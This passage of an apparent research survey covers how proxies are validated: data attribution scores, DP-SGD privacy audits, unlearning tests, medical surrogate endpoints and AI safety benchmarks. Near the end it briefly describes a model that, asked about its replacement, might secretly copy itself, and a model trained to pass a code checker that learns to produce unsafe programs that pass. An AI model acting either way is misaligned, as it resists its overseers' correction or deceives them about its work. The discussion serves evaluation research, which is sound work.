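These choices can change the scores considerably. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from compressed gradients with those from the uncompressed calculation, which scores queries in batches and simplifies their gradients in another way. Both used the same type of curvature estimate, but the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.20 to 0.75 in a small test with 16 pairs of queries.

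### Models trained with and without a pattern

Sindlinger and colleagues then tested whether high-scoring examples contain what the model learned from them. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, it must have done so from the removed sentences. The researchers could check whether those sentences had high influence scores.

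The removal worked better for grammar than for facts. With the largest dataset, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On facts with enough support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The researchers limited the main test to cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which left 261 Wikipedia facts.

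Each test compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". It ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten contained the target. The best recovery rates were 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", at most 51% for questions and for words that need a negation, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, they were 35% in a general collection of text and 26% in Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar, and a method called TrackStar did best on facts. Comparing gradients without a curvature correction consistently did worst.

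The researchers also tried BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query. It found reflexives with 100% precision, matched the best influence method on questions, and did worse on everything else. The perfect score is not very impressive, because a search for "himself" will return sentences containing a reflexive. The poor result on facts is partly due to the test. When the two versions differ only in "France" and "Germany", subtracting one score from the other cancels the words they share and leaves a search for any mention of France. BM25 did much better on facts when the researchers ranked by the correct version alone.

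Many of the sentences that did not contain the target were still related to it. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to scaling gradients to length one.

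A low recovery rate doesn't necessarily mean the scores are wrong. Retraining showed that the removed sentences were needed, but it didn't show that all the others were irrelevant. Sindlinger and colleagues cite concurrent work in which removing the most influential sentences outside such a target set lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Their own results come from one training run per setting, so they don't show how much the scores vary by chance.

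### Doubts about removing one example

Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect might not be what researchers need, because random starting weights and random data order make two training runs on the same data produce different models. Suppose removing an example changes a model's average output by 0.01, while the output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Detecting the change at two standard errors would take about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it.

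In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose a different target: the effect of an example on the whole distribution of outputs across training runs. In a small regression task, removing one data point made predictions vary much more between runs but hardly changed the average prediction, so an estimate of the average effect would make the point look unimportant.

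Training examples also act in groups. If two documents state the same fact, each may have a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though a model trained without both would not learn the fact. Activation patching has the same difficulty with components that can compensate for one another.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied repetition by fine-tuning a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, the share of the right documents that EK-FAC recovered fell from 70% to 45%, while the share recovered by another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to under 10%. Keyword search still performed well because the invented names were distinctive.

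Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss function. The gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Once the model predicts a learned fact with 99% confidence, the tokens that state the fact keep only 1% of their weight in the score, and irrelevant tokens dominate. They replaced cross-entropy with the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient lacks this factor, and averaged only the highest token scores in each document. Recovery rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

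The new loss also did better in a test that removed the top-ranked documents from another dataset and retrained the model. For TRAK, the drop in factual accuracy after removal grew from 8% to 40%. The revised score is further from Koh and Liang's formula, but it is better at finding groups of documents that matter.

Full retraining takes too much compute for most evaluations, so researchers use a proxy for evaluation too. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses the tail-patch score, which measures how much adding the selected examples raises the probability of an output. The paper checks this score by retraining from scratch without those examples.

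### Following the training trajectory

Trajectory-based methods avoid the assumption that training reached a minimum. They follow the effect of an example through the updates that the model actually went through. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, define the target as the change in test loss if training had left example z out of the update at step s and kept everything else the same. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the first-order estimate is

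ηₛ ∇L(z′, θ_T)ᵀ [∏ₜ (I − ηₜHₜ)] ∇L(z, θₛ),

where η is the learning rate, H is the curvature at each step, T is the last step, and the product covers the updates after s. Each later update changes what remains of the example's effect. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, for instance, 20 further updates leave 12% of it.

Most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that averages and rescales gradients, but existing attribution methods used a formula derived for SGD. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both with the results of retraining. The table gives the rank correlations.

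| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The right formula improved the estimates in every case, but they were still poor at high learning rates. The linear approximation is less accurate for larger updates, and its errors accumulate over the rest of training.

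In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) predict the results of retraining much more closely. They fix the initial weights and the order of the data, so the target is how one specific model would have changed, and chance differences between runs no longer matter. They compute the exact derivative of the model's output with respect to the weight given to each training example, through the whole training process. When they removed random 1% subsets of an image classifier's training data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

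These results show that a first-order estimate can work in deep networks if the derivative is exact and the target is a single model. They apply to random subsets, and removing the most influential examples would be a harder test of the linear approximation. The method also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to changes in the data. Many standard procedures do not, but developers can often modify them. Each output requires its own calculation, which takes about as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many outputs at once.

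## Proving privacy and checking that data has been forgotten

Attribution methods estimate how a model would change if developers removed one training example. Differential privacy guarantees that this change is small for every possible example, so that nobody who studies the model can tell with confidence whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

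Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. A lower ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the data. If we ignore δ, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most 73% when ε is 1, and at most 99.97% when ε is 8. In the earlier example of a coin report that is wrong 10% of the time, ε is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Unlike mutual information, which averages over outcomes, ε limits how much even the most revealing outcome can disclose.

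The target quantity is the true ε, the smallest value for which the inequality always holds. Nobody can check every pair of datasets and every set of results for a neural network, so researchers bound the true ε instead. Privacy accounting proves an upper bound from the algorithm's design, and an audit gives a lower bound by attacking the program.

### Training with clipped, noisy gradients

The standard private training method is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent that Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Each update has three steps:

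1. Draw a random batch, including each record independently with a small probability q (Poisson sampling).
2. Compute each record's gradient separately and shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and update the model with the result.

Clipping limits one record's effect on the sum to C, and the noise hides an effect of that size. Random batches help because an attacker doesn't know which updates used the record. Accounting then combines the privacy loss from all the updates.

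Making training private lowers a model's accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracies on the CIFAR-10 photographs of about 60% with a proved ε of 1 and over 80% with an ε of 8, compared with more than 99% without privacy. Developers therefore hope that the true ε is well below the proved one. This is plausible because standard accounting assumes that the attacker sees the model after every update, while many developers release only the final model.

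### What an audit can certify

To audit a training program, researchers choose an unusual example, called a canary, such as a mislabelled picture. They train many models with the canary and many without it, then try to tell the two groups apart, usually by each model's loss on the canary. If the program is private, the true positive rate (how often they detect a canary that was there) and the false positive rate (how often they "detect" one that wasn't) must satisfy

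(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate ≤ e^ε.

Suppose the researchers train 1,000 models on each side and classify every one correctly. By the rule of three, each error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The audit shows only that ε is at least ln(0.997/0.003), or about 5.8. A program that published its training data would get the same result, although its true ε is infinite. Requiring 97.5% confidence in each rate lowers the figure to 5.6.

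This ceiling grows with the logarithm of the number of runs, much like the ln N limit on estimates of mutual information. Ten times as many runs raise it by only 2.3, and certifying an ε of 10 would take about 66,000 runs on each side even with a perfect attack.

Modi and colleagues describe two shortcuts that many researchers use to get higher estimates from fewer runs. One is to choose the attack's threshold on the same models used to measure its success, which favours thresholds that worked by luck. The other is to assume that the error rates follow a formula for Gaussian noise, which isn't generally true of DP-SGD. Measuring success on fresh models often made their estimates 3 to 10 times looser. Another approach plants many canaries in a single training run, but *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) cites evidence that for some algorithms this does not reach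 the true ε even in the limit.

### A filter that brings the audited ε to zero

Modi and colleagues propose that developers try to lower the audited ε as well as the proved one. They added a filter to DP-SGD that scores each training example, usually by the largest entry in its gradient, and permanently drops the highest-scoring examples after each pass through the data. On CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits, the filter dropped five examples per class after each pass, removing 8% to 10% of the data in total. The table shows audits of models with a proved ε of 10.

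| Canary | Data | Audited ε without filter | Audited ε with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Adversarial example | Digits | 3.03 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | Digits | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image along the data's least variable direction | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Image along the data's least variable direction | Digits | 3.46 | 0 |

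Test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each case. The audits used both shortcuts, which tend to raise the estimates, so overly cautious statistics do not explain the zeros. But the researchers trained only 200 models on each side, and without the shortcuts an audit of that size cannot certify an ε above about 4.2.

The proved ε stays at 10. Suppose one dataset has scores of 3 and 5, the other has scores of 3, 5 and 9, and the filter drops the highest-scoring record from each. This leaves 3 in the first dataset and 3 and 5 in the second, so they still differ by one record and the original proof still applies. The proof doesn't give a lower ε, because the record that scored 9 still affects the result by being dropped in place of the record that scored 5. Modi and colleagues looked for this side effect and found that attackers could not detect other examples nearly as well as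 they had detected canaries without the filter.

Either the filter lowered the true ε or the audits miss some leakage, and Modi and colleagues leave both possibilities open. One reason to think the improvement is real is that the filter removes canaries from training instead of hiding the signs that the model memorised them. An earlier defence, HAMP, hid the model's confidence, and an attack that used only predicted labels still detected 28.5% of canaries with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The same attack detected 0.95% when the researchers used the filter without private training. They also tried to design a canary that would evade the filter, and the best design stayed in training for about 17 of the 100 passes on average, compared with about 6 before they penalised detection.

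Canaries are unusual by design and the filter drops unusual examples, so the audits mostly test examples that the filter removes. The researchers tried attackers who could choose gradients directly. In one attack, 500 canaries stayed just below the filter's cutoff, and the audited ε for the whole group was 27.26 with or without the filter. In another, two groups of canaries cancelled each other out until the filter removed one group and exposed the other, which raised the group's audited ε from 4.43 to 27.26.

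These attacks show that the filter can fail, but they don't determine the true ε. Ignoring δ, a value of 27 for 500 records implies only that ε for a single record is at least about 0.05. The attacks need unusual control over training, and attempts to reproduce the cancelling attack with ordinary inputs failed.

The filter also removes rare examples disproportionately, which average accuracy doesn't show. In a test with coloured digits, it removed every example of a colouring that made up 0.5% of its class. When the rare colouring made up 25%, the filter removed 3% to 4% of its examples, compared with about 1% of the common ones. Some of the apparent privacy therefore comes from not learning about minorities. Tuning a method to lower the audited ε creates another problem. The audited ε is only a lower bound on the privacy loss, so it can fall because the known attacks stop working, even if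 the true privacy loss does not.

### When the proof describes a different program

A proved ε can also be too low if the program that ran differs from the one in the proof. The accounting for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, but most programs shuffle the records and divide them into equal batches because that is faster. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged this in 2016 and wrote that they assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

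Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much this substitution matters. With σ = 0.5, δ = 0.000001 and one pass of 10,000 updates, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts with even odds is limited to odds of about 7 to 1 with Poisson sampling, but could reach more than 59,000 to 1 with shuffling. Processing the records in a fixed order gives an ε of about 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy here. With more noise (σ = 1.3), ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

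A shuffled pass uses every record exactly once, so the batches without a given record can help an attacker work out which batch contains it. With Poisson sampling, the other batches give no such clue, and the pass has a 37% chance of never using the record. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that substantial gaps in privacy between the two methods remain over several passes, and developed a practical way to use Poisson sampling on large datasets.

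These calculations concern the worst case, so *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) audited models trained with shuffling. For a small image network with a claimed ε of 1, the audits measured at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000 they measured 0.96, which does not violate the claim. Two common shortcuts in shuffling leaked more. With a claimed ε of 0.1, the audits measured 0.29 when the program shuffled only part of the data at a time and 1.00 when it formed the batches first and shuffled only their order.

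Ordinary programming errors can have the same effect. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a published system that classified handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models with a canary and 100,000 without. Their attack flagged 4.922% of the models trained with the canary and 0.174% of those trained without it. After allowing for sampling error, they found that ε was almost certainly above 2.79. They estimate that 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

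The error occurred because the program divided by the batch size, 4,096, twice. The loss was already an average over the batch, so each example's gradient was 4,096 times smaller before clipping. The code then assumed that clipping had limited an example's influence to the clipping limit divided by 4,096, when it was the full limit, so it added 4,096 times too little noise. The system's developers confirmed the error, and correcting it made the model much less accurate.

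Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found that the standard privacy proof covers the noisy sum of gradients, but many programs then divide that sum by the actual or expected batch size. Adding a record can change this divisor and therefore the size of the noise.

Suppose each update uses all 1,000 records. Adding one more record then shrinks the noise by 0.1%. An attacker who knows the other records can subtract their gradients and measure the noise that remains. With a million parameters, this measurement has a standard error of about 0.07%, so the change is hard to detect. With 100 million parameters, the error is 0.007%, and the change is obvious. The problem disappears if the divisor is a public constant that does not depend on the dataset.

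Wang and colleagues prove that this leakage can exceed the claimed guarantee when every update uses all the records. For smaller batches, their analysis shows only that a violation is possible. They also audited single updates in four published implementations on small datasets and measured more leakage than the standard guarantee allows. Three of the four rely on Opacus, Meta's library for private training. Recent versions of Opacus round the expected batch size down, so an extra record usually doesn't change the divisor. But if q is 0.01, going from 999 records to 1,000 raises the divisor from 9 to 10.

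Audits can reveal such errors, but researchers disagree about what a failed attack shows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) says that a failed attack can assure users, at some level of confidence, that the program meets its guarantee. Tramèr and colleagues note that a failed attack with their canary would not have confirmed privacy, because the guarantee covers every possible example. Their view is safer unless the audit is known to come close to the true ε, and the 2025 review concludes that no audit of DP-SGD is yet efficient, realistic and tight at once. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes inspecting a program's internal steps, because testing only inputs and outputs has limits for complex pipelines.

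### The target of unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of certain data after training, for example when someone asks a company to delete their records. The usual target is that models after unlearning should be indistinguishable from models retrained without the data (Naderloui, Yan et al., 2025, *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*). A model trained with a very low ε already comes close to this for a single record. But the guarantee weakens quickly for groups, since an ε of 0.1 for one record guarantees only an ε of 10 for 100 records.

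The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that retraining a large language model for every deletion request is too expensive, so evaluators use proxies. They check whether the model's accuracy matches that of a retrained model, where one exists, whether an attacker can tell that the data was in the training set (a membership test), or whether the model still answers questions about the data.

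Refusing to answer is a weak proxy for forgetting, because a model can refuse while keeping the information. A model that had never seen a person's records would also have no reason to refuse questions about that person in particular. Matching a model retrained without the data is not always the right target, because a developer who removes dangerous knowledge wants the model to be unable to provide it, and a retrained model might still infer it from the remaining data.

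### Averages that hide the examples most at risk

Matching accuracy is weak evidence that two models behave the same way on individual examples. If an unlearned model and a retrained one each answer 60% of the questions about the deleted data correctly, they may be getting different questions right.

Membership tests have a similar problem when evaluators average the results. Suppose a developer deletes 1,000 records, and an attacker can always identify 10 of them but has to guess on the other 990. The attacker's average accuracy is 50.5%, which is almost the same as guessing on every record. Naderloui and colleagues designed attacks tailored to individual examples and targeted the most vulnerable ones. Against one common unlearning method, they detected at least 20% of the deleted images in two datasets and up to 54% of deleted word sequences, with a false positive rate of 1%. They found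 that earlier tests, which averaged over examples or chose them at random, had substantially underestimated the leakage.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that an example can fail a membership test without having been forgotten. Such a test is trained to separate training examples from examples the model has never seen, but unlearned examples may produce activations unlike those of either group. The paper calls the resulting error unavoidable, but its theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, and that bound grows with the mismatch. The paper's alternative method treats the activations of unlearned examples as a mixture of those from the other two groups, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that unlearned examples are fundamentally different.

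### Comparing the proxies with retrained models

Khan, Laga and Sohel (*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, 2026) tested the proxies against a ground truth. They fine-tuned models to answer questions about images, applied six unlearning methods at three strengths, and compared the 234 resulting models with reference models fine-tuned without the deleted data. 170 of the unlearned models kept an accuracy of at least 70% on the remaining data. Of these, 78% had accuracy scores closer to the reference model's than before unlearning, but 94% had activations further from it.

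Membership test results were almost unrelated to how close a model's accuracy scores were to the retrained model's (rank correlation −0.14, with a confidence interval that includes zero). Lower accuracy on the deleted data was usually a good sign in the 170 models that still worked well. In the others, this measure ranked the unlearning methods in the wrong order because strong unlearning had damaged the whole model.

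In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the answer options during training and again for the test. Unlearned models still answered 25% of the supposedly forgotten science questions correctly, compared with 6% for the retrained model. The activation result is harder to interpret because two valid retrained models could also differ from each other internally.

Mistakes in the test data can distort all of these measures. One benchmark had 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so after a random split, about half of the questions meant for deletion also appeared in the data to be kept.

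### Tests that add information

Evaluators also try to recover removed knowledge by training the model a little more or by searching for prompts that bring it back. Earlier work restored almost all of a model's lost accuracy this way and concluded that unlearning is shallow. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) questions this conclusion because the test itself can give the model the removed information.

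One experiment used a language model released before a set of questions about fictional authors was written. Training the model on some of these questions made it noticeably better at answering questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered. The questions evidently contained patterns that gave away answers, so a similar improvement after unlearning would not prove that a model still had the knowledge.

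Prompts can have the same effect. In one earlier test, an automatically optimised prompt raised accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 four-choice questions. Feng and colleagues calculate that the prompt could hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode that many correct answers. This shows only that the prompt had room for the answers, and the optimiser was given fewer than ten examples. For stronger evidence, they optimised a prompt on a model that had memorised the test, then used that prompt with the original model, which had not unlearned anything. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

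The answer format can also reverse the conclusion. With an optimised prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it chose a letter, but 26.3% when researchers checked the answer it wrote out. In another test, one unlearning method slightly reduced answer recovery when the model chose between letters, but raised it above the original model's level when the model wrote the answers. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Pal (2025) reviewed twelve unlearning methods and found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success and fails to capture what the model generates.

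Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information a test can add, reporting that limit, and testing in every format users might choose. They also suggest checking whether a prompt much shorter than a deleted text can make the model reproduce that text. If one can, the model very probably still stores the text, but failing to find such a prompt is inconclusive.

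## Testing a proxy before relying on it

Researchers usually found the gaps in unlearning tests, privacy proofs and patching experiments after others had relied on the results. Medicine has a formal theory for checking a proxy beforehand. Trials that wait to see whether patients die or recover are slow and expensive, so medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

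### The CAST trial

People with a certain kind of irregular heartbeat are almost four times as likely to die of heart problems. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed these beats, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for severe cases. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether the drugs saved lives (Fleming and DeMets, 1996, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*).

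The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs reduced deaths among people who had survived a heart attack. It admitted only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, then gave them either a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. Later results showed that moricizine, the third drug in the trial, also raised the risk of death.

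The irregular beats did predict death, but this correlation was not enough to justify relying on them as a proxy. The invented figures below show how a drug can improve a proxy and harm patients while the correlation still holds.

| Group | Patients with many irregular beats | Deaths among them | Deaths among the others | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 50% | 8% | 2% | 5.0% |
| Drug | 10% | 13% | 7% | 7.6% |

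In both groups, patients with many irregular beats die more often. The drug makes such patients much rarer, but it also raises everyone's risk of death by five percentage points through some other mechanism.

### Prentice's criteria and trial-level evidence

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a definition that excludes such cases. A valid surrogate is one for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let λ be the death rate at a given time, S the history of the surrogate up to then, and Z the treatment. The two main criteria are

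λ(S, Z) = λ(S), and λ(S) is not the same for every S.

The first criterion means that patients with the same surrogate value have the same risk of death whichever treatment they receive. The invented example fails this criterion, because patients with few irregular beats have a 2% risk on placebo and a 7% risk on the drug. The second criterion requires the surrogate to predict the outcome, and it is the only one that a correlation can establish.

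Whether a surrogate is valid depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a test score in AI may track safety across existing models but stop tracking it under a training method that raises the score in a new way.

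The first criterion is hard to verify. Researchers often treat it as met if the treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer statistically significant after they adjust for the surrogate. A small trial can pass this test because it has too little data to detect the remaining effect. Adjusting for the surrogate can also mislead if something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains.

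Later methods therefore compare whole trials. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) distinguishes individual-level association, where patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, from trial-level association, where treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Showing a trial-level association usually takes data from many randomised trials, each of which supplies one estimate of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and one of its effect on the outcome. Researchers can then calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant improvement in the outcome.

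Some surrogates pass these tests. To find out whether a drug that slows the decline in kidney function also prevents kidney failure in chronic kidney disease, researchers combined 66 trials with 186,312 participants (Odler and Fu, 2024, *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression*). Treatment effects on the three-year rate of decline explained 97% of the variation in effects on the clinical outcome, with an uncertainty range of 82% to 100% (*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*). Treatments with no effect on the decline also had little or no average effect on the outcome, as expected under Prentice's first criterion.

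Evidence that a proxy tracks its target is often missing. The Food and Drug Administration lists 37 surrogates that can support the approval of drugs for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, researchers found no supporting analysis of combined trials, according to FDAnews' *Biomarkers Supporting Drug Approvals Lack Strong Supporting Data, Study Says* (2024).

### Construct validity

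Medical researchers can eventually count deaths, but psychologists have no comparable final measurement of anxiety or extraversion. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that psychologists test a network of predictions instead. For example, if a theory of anxiety predicts that anxious people will behave differently in certain situations, scores on a good anxiety test should fit that prediction. If they don't, the test or the theory may be wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the attribute.

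In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check in which researchers measure at least two attributes, each with at least two methods. Measurements of the same attribute by different methods should agree, and they should agree more closely than measurements of different attributes by the same method.

Suppose researchers measure honesty and caution in 50 language models, both by questionnaire and by watching the models carry out tasks. If the two questionnaire scores correlate at 0.8, but the questionnaire score for honesty correlates at only 0.3 with observed honesty, the questionnaires probably measure how models answer questionnaires rather than how honestly they behave.

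In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that many safety tests have this weakness. A typical test describes a situation in a paragraph and asks what the model would do. In one example, a model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. A model working as an agent would have to notice the planned replacement in a stream of emails, chat messages and files, and nobody would suggest copying. They consider their evidence preliminary and leave open whether answers to such questions predict behaviour.

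*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Only 79 (38%) based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. About two thirds (68%) tested single exchanges with a model, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and advise reading the counts as trends. Citing a standard doesn't make a proxy valid, since the standard may itself rely on a weak link between proxy and target, but readers can at least see what the score is supposed to mean.

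Yu and colleagues show how a benchmark score can point to the wrong problem. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of test requests about violence and extremism and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so violence looks like the weaker area. They propose multiplying the share of requests a model answers by how common such requests are in real use. Violent requests made up 0.79% of real queries and sexual ones 5.93%, which gives about 1.5 and 9 answered requests per 1,000 queries. By this measure, the model answers about six times as many sexual requests as violent ones. Their published table gives 11.5 and 1.2, which does not follow from their inputs. The calculation also assumes that real requests in each category are as harmful as the test prompts.

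### Cases with known answers

The most direct way to test a proxy is to apply it where researchers know the target quantity. They can create such cases by calculating the mutual information of two Gaussian variables, compiling a program into a network, planting a pathway in a model, or retraining a model without certain sentences. If the proxy gives the wrong answer in one of these cases, it is unreliable for at least cases of that kind.

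A correct answer is weaker evidence than a wrong one, because cases with known answers tend to lack whatever makes the real ones hard. Compiled networks, for instance, have almost none of the interactions that make patching results ambiguous. Researchers should therefore build the suspected difficulty into the test. They should also hold out some known cases while tuning the method. Otherwise, the test shows only that someone who knows the answer can find settings that produce it.

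### Controls on untrained networks

An untrained network has random weights and has learned nothing. If a method gives the same output for a trained network and an untrained one, that output is not evidence of what the network learned in training.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. The researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps from some methods, including plain gradients, changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed much the same even though the classifier no longer worked. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a classifier. People had found the maps convincing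 because the outlines fell on the objects.

Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, have a similar problem. To judge whether a feature is meaningful, researchers often have a language model describe it and then test how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) found that autoencoders trained on random networks scored about as well as those trained on real language models. A likely reason is that a random network still gives different words different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to one word. Such a feature is easy to describe but doesn't show what the network computes.

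The features of trained models may still be meaningful, but the score doesn't distinguish trained networks from random ones, so researchers need a measure on which trained networks do better. Passing the control is weak evidence for a proxy, because a saliency method could respond to the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. A flexible method can also exploit structure in random networks, as the searches for alignments with an algorithm showed.

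### Two bounds, two proxies and the highest possible score

Researchers can sometimes bound the target from both above and below. If an attack makes a classifier fail on 25 of 100 images, and a proof guarantees correct answers on 60 of the 100, the classifier's accuracy on those images under the worst permitted changes is between 60% and 75%. Privacy audits and proofs can bound privacy loss in the same way. Both bounds must concern the same model and the same set of changes. If the gap between them is wide, researchers can't tell from the gap alone which bound is loose. Even when it is narrow, the bounds may share an error. In the image example, both use numerical distance as a proxy for whether a change preserves an image's meaning.

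When no bounds are available, a second proxy can help, but only if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose two safety scores each equal the target (variance 1) plus a shared error (variance 3) and separate noise (variance 1), all independent of one another. The scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, but each has a correlation of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the target. Disagreement between proxies is more informative than agreement, since it shows that at least one is wrong or that they measure different things.

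The highest value a method could report is also easy to work out. For instance, a privacy audit with 1,000 models on each side cannot certify an ε above about 5.8. If a company used this audit and approved every training program with an audited ε below 6, it would never reject one.

Benchmarks can fail to distinguish between models even when scores are below the formal maximum. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, of which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning the best models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart well. Calculating the maximum shows when a result carries no information, but a score well below the maximum can still be wrong.

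### Checking again after optimisation

A proxy that is accurate on a model's ordinary outputs may become inaccurate once training changes those outputs. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are unsafe. An automatic checker approves every safe program and rejects every unsafe one except for one odd type, which makes up 0.1% of all programs. Only about one in 900 approved programs is unsafe. If developers then reward the model for passing the checker, the odd type may become common because it is an easy way to pass. If it grows to 20% of all programs and the other unsafe types disappear, every program passes and one in five is unsafe, although the checker has not changed.

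To detect this, developers have to measure the target again on the trained model's outputs, using a method not used in training. The result applies only to the amount of optimisation the model has had so far. In the reward-model experiments, the true score rose before it fell, so an early check would have shown only improvement. Developers who use the second measure to choose between many training runs are also optimising it, and eventually need a third measure.

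### Correcting a proxy with a few exact measurements

Sometimes researchers can measure the target exactly, but doing so every time is impractical. They can then use a few exact measurements to estimate the proxy's typical error. Zhang and colleagues developed this idea in October 2026 for attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component of a model.

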